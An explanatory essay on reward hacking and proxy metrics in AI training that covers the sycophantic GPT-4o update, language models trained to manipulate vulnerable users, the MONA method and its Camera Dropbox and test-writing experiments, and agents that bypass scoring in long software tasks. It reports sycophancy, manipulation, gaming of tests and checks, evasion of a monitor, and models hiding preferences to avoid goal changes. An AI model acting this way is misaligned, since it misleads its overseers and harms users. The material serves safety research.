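The experts largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which describes the Netflix tests, concludes that the benefit of running more and shorter tests probably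 outweighs the lost accuracy. However, 95 percent agreement is less impressive if most changes have no detectable effect. If 90 of 100 changes have no detectable effect at either time, a short-term measure that misses half of the other ten still agrees with the long-term result in 95 cases.

Most of the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
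|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
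| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort to complete each search | People came back less often |

A developer who trained a system on the early results would have rejected both improvements and accepted the removal of the quality signals.

The rarity of reversals is weak evidence about AI training. Platforms usually end clearly bad experiments early, so the experiments that run long are not a fair sample. People also designed most of the tested changes to improve the service, whereas training searches for whatever raises the score. One expert described how a team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

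There is less evidence from systems that learn directly from a long-term measure. One example is the live test at Spotify described above. Another is *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which trained policies to decide which newspaper subscribers should get discounts. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice. A policy trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue gave similar results to one trained on the actual 18-month figures, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

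All these outcomes are also business results. Someone who wants to stop scrolling but can't counts as a success on every measure of retention, so even a perfect prediction of retention can be a poor guide to whether users benefit.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

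On May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

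Changes that look harmless one at a time can together cause training to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest answer scores 8 − 3w in total and the flattering answer 6 + 3w, so the honest answer wins as long as w is below 1/3. If two changes each raise w by 0.2 from a starting point of 0, each would pass when tested on its own, but together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

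Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery that earned good ratings in training could also earn them in the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the training reward. None of the tests before the release measured sycophancy specifically.

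OpenAI said it would add such tests, allow concerns about behavior to block a release even when metrics are good, and give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not if the chatbot changed people's standards so that they never regretted it.

### Changing what users want

A system can raise its satisfaction score by giving people more of what they want or by making them want what it can easily supply. Suppose a news service satisfies a reader with broad interests 60 percent of the time. After it shows him months of stories about celebrity scandals, he cares about little else, and it satisfies him 90 percent of the time. His ratings are sincere, but he might have hated this result before his interests narrowed.

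In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that training a recommender on long-term engagement gives it an incentive to shift people's tastes in this way. They proposed predicting such shifts before release and penalizing those that differ too much from a set of safe shifts, such as how tastes would have changed without the recommender. In simulations, this prevented manipulation while keeping people engaged. Like the impact penalties described earlier, the method depends on its baseline, and nobody can observe how a real person's tastes would have developed without recommendations.

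In a 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues asked which of a person's preferences should count when an AI system can change them. They compared eight answers, and each either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious. Judging only by a person's original preferences, for instance, would count a music course as a failure if it taught someone to love opera.

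In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler.

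Later research with real people adds to the concern, though it doesn't show that any deployed system learned to change preferences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattering models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the good of others. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI, but that their well-being did not improve. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings as reasons to change what chatbots are trained to do.

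### Training on well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for people's long-term well-being. They use "well-being" to mean how well someone's life goes over time, which includes fewer regrets, progress toward personal goals and more accurate beliefs. People would choose this mode themselves, for example when they want help with a relationship or a hard decision. The paper still treats immediate preference as a reasonable goal for coding, summaries and similar tasks.

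In one of the paper's examples, a user repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. Answering once that the other person is probably just busy may be fine. Over several weeks, such answers can keep the user from facing the situation, but none would be rated poorly on its own.

The paper treats this as a credit-assignment problem, made harder because companies rarely measure later well-being. It describes three training signals:

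- The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view.
- A more expensive one trains a value model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and uses its predictions as rewards along the way.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results, such as whether people ended up with less regret or more clarity.

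The features in the first signal are surrogates, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to check them against outcomes that matter. A chatbot could learn to mention the other person's point of view in every answer, whether or not doing so helped. The value model spreads a reward over time, but somebody still has to define what counts as a good result. Comparing results avoids having to credit each answer, but it requires follow-up. It also rewards a chatbot for talking people out of their regrets, so the problem of changing preferences remains.

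One objection is that long-term well-being is too hard to measure, and that trying to do so would lead companies to collect intimate data. Anderson and colleagues reply that the data should be minimal and voluntary, and that companies already train on engagement and similar measures, which also affect people's lives but get less scrutiny. They suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

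Comparing two models' effects on well-being is much easier than measuring the effect of a single answer. If one model improves well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the other, about 800 people per model are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. A difference of a fiftieth of a standard deviation would require about 20,000 people per model, which a large company could still manage. The effect of a single answer would usually be far smaller. Voluntary surveys also miss everyone who doesn't reply.

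Another objection is that training a chatbot to improve people's lives is paternalistic, because people disagree about what well-being is and the company would be imposing its own view. The paper proposes letting people choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to justify any disagreement by citing the person's own goals or the evidence, and the person could always overrule it or switch modes. This handles open disagreement better than gradual influence, because people can't overrule influence they don't notice. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can also steer people, and they want independent scrutiny of both.

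Some critics would leave training alone and change the product instead, for instance by adding reminders to take a break. The paper argues that such features would work against a model still rewarded in training for pleasing people. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches and no model trained the way it proposes.

### Using several measures

Averaging several measures reduces noise if their errors are independent. In the earlier case, benefit has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 9, so benefit accounts for a tenth of the score's variance. Averaging nine such measures cuts the noise variance to 1, which raises benefit's share to a half. But if 4 of the 9 units of noise variance come from an error that all the measures share, averaging can't remove those 4 units. The noise variance is then 4 + 5/9, and benefit's share rises only to 18 percent.

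Thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and frequency of use may all reward flattery, so combining them would leave much of the problem unsolved. Adding a measure with different weaknesses, such as whether the advice was factually correct, would help more than adding another measure of approval.

Adding measures also makes an index harder to understand. The experts in the study by Sigerson and colleagues mostly preferred simple surrogates and often found it hard to improve on the early value of the long-term measure itself. Learning the weights from experiments alone requires at least one long experiment per measure, and few platforms have run enough of them.

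### Checking against real outcomes

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. Even a few are valuable, because they can reveal that a surrogate improves when the long-term outcome gets worse. The experiments have to be recent and similar to the case at hand. A surrogate that works for notifications may fail for rankings, and one fitted to last year's chatbot may fail for a model trained to maximize that surrogate.

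Chance can make a surrogate look more predictive than it is. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both its early and late results will look good. Over many experiments, this makes early and late results correlated even if none of the changes being tested had any effect. A simple remedy is to randomly split each experiment's participants in half, then take the early results from one half and the late results from the other.

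Developers also need to keep some outcome measures out of training. If they reward the chatbot for good results on the follow-up surveys they use as a check, it may learn to influence the answers, and the surveys would become another proxy.

### Limiting optimization

If true quality first rises and then falls, developers can stop training near the peak. A common method is to penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping early and did not produce higher true quality at a given distance from the original model, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

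The proxy score keeps rising after long-term benefit peaks, so developers can't tell from the score when to stop optimizing for it. They could save versions of a model from several points in training, give each to a random group of users and compare the results after two months. They would still train on the proxy within each round, but would use the two-month results to decide how far to optimize for it.

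In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally for limiting AI capabilities. In their mathematical model, the designer can convey only a limited amount of information about which outcomes are good. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable results. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its reward, which no current system does. It also assumes that the reward is fixed, so it does not directly cover developers who keep correcting the reward as long-term results come in.

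## Reward hacking over several steps, and limits on the training horizon

Developers can limit how far ahead training lets rewards influence a decision, instead of limiting the agent's capabilities. This has a drawback, because training needs a longer horizon to penalize a quick patch for the trouble it causes later. But later rewards are only scores, and an agent that acts early enough may be able to influence them.

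Suppose the agent with the five software tasks can also use the first task to make the project's tests more lenient. This earns 5 points, and the agent can then submit hasty work that earns 10 points on every later task. The table shows the total reward by the number of tasks in an episode.

| Tasks in the episode | Patch | Careful fix | Lenient tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
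| 3 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| 5 | 28 | 39 | 45 |

No episode length teaches the agent to choose the careful fix. In short episodes, the patch earns the most reward. Episodes long enough to make the patch unattractive also make it worthwhile for the agent to interfere with the scoring by making the tests lenient.

### Hacks that need more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the high return depends on at least two steps that would not produce it separately. For example, an agent might loosen the tests for its work and then do hasty work that passes them. Loosening the tests earns little by itself, and the hasty work would fail the original tests. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it can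 react to, so a long answer from a chatbot is one step.

Reward hacks that take several steps are harder to catch. With ten possible actions per step, an overseer has 10 single actions to check but 100,000 five-step sequences. Even an overseer who sees every step may not understand the strategy. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Nobody had to understand the move to trust the result, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. But when the reward might be flawed, a high-scoring strategy that overseers don't understand could be either a good new strategy or a way of exploiting the flaw.

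Developers usually deal with reward hacking by watching for it and changing the reward when they find it. This fails if nobody notices the hack.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, presented a method that doesn't depend on noticing the hack at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains each action only on its own immediate reward, but that reward includes a judgment about the future:

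r = rᴵ + rᴬ

The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, scores what the action achieved right away. The *foresight approval*, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the action's consequences, of how much the action will help later. The training program splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm.

In the software example, suppose the overseer guesses that the four later tasks will be worth 20 points after the patch and 30 after the careful fix. It sees no particular benefit in lenient tests and guesses 24. The options then score 30, 37 and 29, so training favors the careful fix. This holds as long as the overseer's guess for the lenient tests is below 32, where they would tie with the fix, even if it doesn't recognize them as cheating.

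The overseer must base approval on an estimate of real usefulness, not of future scores. If an overseer approved of lenient tests because they correctly predicted that the tests would bring 40 more points, they would give the tests 45 points and reward the hack.

Potential-based shaping would not solve this problem because it keeps the later rewards, so the lenient tests would still have the highest return. Scoring every step isn't enough either if later scores still count toward earlier actions.

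### What the agent has an incentive to control

An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could increase what it is trained to maximize by controlling that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has this incentive on the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent with ordinary training also has it on later states and rewards.

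The proof represents causes and effects as a diagram of arrows. A control incentive on X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to a reward that the agent maximizes. Ordinary training contains chains of this kind:

action → state → next state → … → later state → later reward

Under MONA, an action affects its own training only by changing the state in ways that affect the immediate reward or the approval. The action still affects later rewards. For example, lenient tests would raise the scores on tasks two to five, but MONA doesn't use those scores to train the action that made the tests lenient.

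The result depends on later states not affecting the approval. An arrow from a later state to the approval would complete a chain from the agent's action, through that state, to the approval. The agent would then have an incentive to control that state again.

The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Letting the agent explain the action first gives the overseer more information, but can also make the overseer easier to mislead.

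Even without an incentive to carry out a multi-step hack, an agent may take the first step because it happens to look good by itself, and then discover the rest. Farquhar and colleagues also show that more foresight doesn't always bring more reward. In one small decision problem, an agent that considers only the next reward ends with 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Because of such cases, they could not prove that a given horizon rules out all longer hacks. They still consider hacks that an agent finds by accident much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for.

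### Writing tests and then code

In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, solved each programming problem in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing the code. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but had no instruction to check whether they were thorough. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The agent could therefore score well by writing correct but trivial tests.

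The test score counted only a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose trivial tests lower the test score from 1 to 0.8 and raise the code score from 0.6 to 1. After weighting, the agent loses 0.02 points on the first step and gains 0.4 on the second. Ordinary training counts both changes toward the reward for the test-writing step, while MONA counts only the loss.

The researchers used the same scores for both methods and ran each ten times. After 300 to 400 updates, both agents were writing better code. After about 500, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted it. Ordinary training produced a higher training reward than MONA but a lower score on separate, high-quality tests.

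MONA's success here depended partly on the judge. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the judge probably rated thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If trivial and thorough tests had earned the same reward, MONA would not have favored either, and the agent's choice would have depended on its initial habits.

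Lindner considers the imperfect judge a fair model of a human overseer, who might not recognize a hack but would find ten identical tests odd and rate them a little lower. This is plausible for crude hacks like these, but a more capable agent might find first steps that look normal.

MONA also left a single-step hack available. On the second step, the agent could write code that listed the expected answer for each test. It sometimes did, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. Lindner argues that such hacks are easier to detect and fix because they must fit into one step.

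### Hacking as the horizon grows

The researchers used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox to study longer sequences. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move, but the designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it records a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two.

Suppose each box pushed in earns 1 and each move loses 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 5 moves, the return is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 15, the return is 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favors blocking the camera. In the MONA version, the approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box. A move toward the hole leaves 4 more moves, so it scores −0.01 for the move plus 0.96 in approval, or 0.95. A detour toward the camera that leaves 6 more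 moves scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93, so the agent moves toward the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues then counted the agent's real rewards over more and more steps, using approval to account for everything after that. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

They also added random errors to the approval. The two moves in the example differ by only 0.02, so even modest errors can reverse the choice. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could still find a horizon that gave good performance and no hacking.

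The safe range of training horizons depended on how complicated the hack was. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could be trained with a longer horizon without learning to block it. In practice, a designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to guess cautiously.

In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training made it stop. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards, not only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

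### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
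| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well and approve it |
| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can exploit anything that the simulation includes |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

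They expect the second option to be right in many cases. In an experiment with loan applications, they instead had a separate, unchanging model finish each task and based the approval on the result. Multi-step hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the other model's decision, even though each action was still trained only on its own reward.

Relying on an overseer's predictions can reduce performance. MONA provably finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of acting optimally from then on, but an overseer who knew that value would have little need for the agent. A more useful proof shows that if the approval equals the return an expert would earn from the resulting state, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert's usual action earns 6 now and leaves 28 for later, while another earns 9 now and leaves 27. The MONA agent would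 choose the second action, worth 36, while an agent that only imitated the expert would choose the first, worth 34.

A system trained with MONA can outperform an expert, but it would probably not have found AlphaGo's surprising move, because nobody would have approved of that move in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for systems that people can no longer evaluate reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

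### A learned overseer

The gridworld's approval came from an exact calculation of good behavior, which no real overseer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that calculation with an overseer that learned from examples. The table compares the best run using a learned overseer with the MONA researchers' published reference runs.

| Result | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned overseer |
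|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and pushed in extra boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The agent with the learned overseer never hacked, but it mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath warns that it may have had too little training to learn either the task or the hack. The reference runs had about 650 times as much training, and with that much the agent might have become competent, started hacking or done both. Most of the new results also come from single runs.

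The learned overseer consisted of two simple models. One estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior, the other how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the overseer's approval was the first estimate minus the second. Building such an overseer requires examples already identified as hacking. Real overseers may lack these, and MONA is most valuable when nobody can identify them.

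### Foresight and hindsight

Unlike MONA, hindsight feedback includes consequences in the reward, and the two methods address different failures. RLHS, the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, targets single answers that look better than they turn out to be, such as the chatbot's false claim that television B had 8K resolution. MONA would not prevent that claim, because the chatbot makes it in one step and an overseer without the product details might well believe it.

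MONA addresses the opposite case, in which evidence about the outcome is less reliable than a judgment made in advance. Suppose an agent that runs a shop's advertising changes the sales report in March so that it no longer subtracts returned goods. The June report then seems to show that sales have risen, so an evaluator who reads it will rate the agent's earlier decisions highly. An overseer judging the change in March would only have to ask whether it would help sell anything.

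Suppose instead that the agent ends a popular discount in March, and the shop earns more by June because customers stop waiting for sales. An overseer might reject this decision in advance, while a reward based on accurate hindsight would favor it.

| | Foresight approval in MONA | Hindsight feedback in RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Failure it addresses | Early steps that distort later scores | Answers that seem better than they are |
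| What the overseer needs | The ability to predict whether an action will help | Accurate information about the outcome, real or simulated |
| Main cost | Loses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand | Requires waiting for outcomes or simulating them |
| Remaining weakness | Actions that mislead the overseer immediately | Actions that distort the outcome evidence or exploit its gaps |

Farquhar and colleagues think foresight approval, combined with other methods that help overseers judge single steps, will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. They present their loan result as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. The result is a fair warning about scores based on flawed outcomes, but they did not test RLHS. For a chatbot that recommends televisions, hindsight feedback seems better, because somebody can check the product details and the chatbot cannot change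 them. The case for MONA gets stronger as agents gain more control over the records, tests and people that determine their scores.

A compromise is to let the overseer watch the whole episode before approving each action. This makes judging much easier, but it also brings back multi-step reward hacking, because if several actions together mislead the overseer about the result, the overseer will approve all of them.

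Developers could instead use real outcomes only to check how well the overseer predicts. But each time they adjust the overseer to match those outcomes, its approval depends on them a little more.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has a serious drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback is that overseers must predict consequences instead of waiting to see them. For example, it is easier to tell whether an email was a good idea after the reply arrives. Training AlphaGo on approval would have required someone who already knew the value of each move, and Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

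Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that approval demands more from the overseer. He replied that some consequences take so long to appear that somebody has to predict them anyway, and that designers may not want to leave the prediction to an agent whose goals they don't trust. He also expected overseers to have help from other AI systems to remain more capable than the agent they were training.

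Ngo also argued that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the present. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Any such approval corresponds to an ordinary reward that makes the same policy optimal:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × highest M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available there. Suppose γ is 1 and the approval equals the true total return, which is 28 for the patch and 39 for the careful fix. The highest approval on the second task is 18 after the patch and 32 after the fix. The formula then gives rewards of 28 − 18 = 10 and 39 − 32 = 7, exactly as in the original example. An agent could do well under either system by planning five tasks ahead.

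Shah accepted that myopic training doesn't necessarily create short-sighted thinking. He thought its main benefit was that small errors in approval are less likely to cause disasters than small errors in reward. Suppose the designer overrates an action by 1 point and the agent can repeat it 100 times. In ordinary training, the error adds up to 100 points, which may be enough to make the agent abandon its task. If the error is in approval instead, it adds only 1 point to each decision, so it changes the agent's choice only when the correct action is better by less than a point.

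Ngo answered that an overseer's errors may not stay so small. If the overseer approves of actions by predicting their outcomes, and overrates one outcome by 100 points, every action that leads toward that outcome may get up to 100 extra points. Shah's claim therefore holds for separate mistakes about individual actions, but not for a mistake about which outcomes are good.

How much this matters depends on how people judge actions. Shah thought that people often rely on habits and rules. Most people, for instance, reject killing one person to save five others with his organs, without adding up the consequences. Ngo expected overseers to resort to predicting outcomes for new and complicated strategies, where habits and rules offer little help.

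### Tampering and manipulation

The formula assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training. Ngo acknowledged that if an agent can raise its score at some later step by tampering, ordinary training will teach it to seek out that step, while myopic training largely won't. But he thought an agent was unlikely to discover such tampering by chance. An agent that tampered would probably have already intended to, so he thought developers should concentrate on preventing that intention.

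The MONA experiments are evidence against this view, because ordinary training led agents to hacks that they had not started with. However, the researchers designed those environments so that agents could find a hack. They also expected ordinary training to teach collusion in another environment, where agents bid against each other in auctions. The agents tried several ways of colluding, some of which brought higher rewards, but did not settle on any of them. The researchers suspect a problem with their training setup. The result at least shows that ordinary training doesn't teach agents every hack that would increase their reward.

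Ngo's argument about manipulation applies to MONA more directly. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the agent plans to include propaganda for AI, an overseer who predicts the rest of the book in detail may be persuaded by the propaganda before the agent has written it. An overseer who can't predict in that much detail avoids this, but Ngo doubted that one could train an agent for complicated work. Designing a rocket, for instance, depends on details at least as fine as those in a persuasive text.

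Filan raised this example with Lindner. Earlier in the interview, Lindner had argued that MONA will reward a hack only if it looks at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the strategies an agent tries first will probably look worse. This makes manipulation less likely but still possible. Ngo's dilemma is most serious for an overseer who imagines the agent's future work in full. An overseer who asks only whether a paragraph improves the story is at less risk from later chapters, but will also miss some of what makes a book good.

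### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Training on distant outcomes might also teach an agent to care about what happens after the last reward. An episode may last only an hour, but developers could keep revising its reward for six months as they learn how the work turned out. Some people who worry about AI takeover think it would be natural for companies to do this, because it would improve an agent's long-range planning.

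An agent trained this way could do well by wanting its projects to succeed within six months, or by wanting them to succeed indefinitely. The two goals usually lead to the same actions, so the rewards do little to distinguish them. An agent that wanted indefinite success would have more reason to preserve its influence and resist changes to its goal.

A short-term goal and a longer-lasting one conflict when an action loses points before the training cutoff but gains more afterward. Suppose an agent gives up 2 points in month five to gain 10 in month eight. Training with a six-month cutoff counts only the loss, which discourages the longer-lasting goal. This correction works only if such choices come up in training and the agent acts on its real goal when they do. An agent that understood that it was being trained might keep the 2 points to avoid being changed.

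Some researchers say a model is "playing the training game" when it acts to earn good ratings because it knows that it is in training. *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, on the blog Cold Takes, defends the view that this could lead to an AI takeover. Its author had trouble describing near-term experiments that would change her mind much, because the models of that time lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation that the training game requires. That description of models is now out of date, so experiments should be more informative than she expected.

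The evidence is indirect. In the gridworld, a longer horizon led to more hacking, but the extra reward always arrived before the episode ended. None of the MONA experiments tested whether an agent would give up reward for something that happened afterward. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on episodes of different lengths, then offer each copy a choice that reduces its reward during the episode and brings a benefit only afterward. If copies with longer training horizons made that sacrifice more often, that would strengthen the concern, although an agent that recognized the test could hide its preference.

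A system can plan further ahead than its training horizon. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict only the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. A short horizon therefore can't guarantee short-term goals. Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses bad behavior that training rewards. It offers much less protection against a goal the model picked up elsewhere, for instance from human writing.

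### Long-running agents and their scoring

Agents try to get around their scoring during long tasks, even tasks they have not been trained on. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. It tested 13 combinations of language model and agent software in 1,300 total attempts. No combination solved more than 30 percent of the projects.

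In 13.8 percent of attempts, an agent appeared to try to exploit the scoring at least once. In 10.2 percent, it submitted work that clearly bypassed the intended task. None of these 132 submissions earned a reward. Desai and colleagues call the rates lower bounds because their review, which relied partly on a language model, could find only exploits that left visible traces. For the same reason, the finding that no such submission earned a reward applies only to those the review identified.

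The rates varied widely between models, so long tasks don't make exploitation inevitable. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0 percent of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5 percent. The surrounding software also mattered. In a sample of GPT-5.5's failed attempts, reward hacking was the main cause of failure in 57 percent with one agent program and 24 percent with another.

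These results don't show that long training horizons caused the behavior. The study had no short tasks for comparison, and the rates include exploits that need only one step. Desai and colleagues do cite another benchmark in which the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests widened as the amount of code grew.

If developers trained agents on such projects, even a small number of undetected exploits could matter. Suppose a solved project earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. An agent that solves 30 percent of projects honestly would score higher by always attempting a bypass only if the checks missed more than 30 percent of bypasses. If it solves only 2 percent, it would gain from bypassing once the miss rate exceeded 2 percent. Checks therefore need to be stricter on harder projects, where agents succeed honestly less often.

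Deducting a point for every detected bypass would raise the second threshold from 2 to 51 percent. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that such penalties may teach an agent with ordinary training to avoid detection. Under MONA, an early step that only makes a later bypass harder to detect would get no extra reward, unless the overseer saw some other reason to approve of it.
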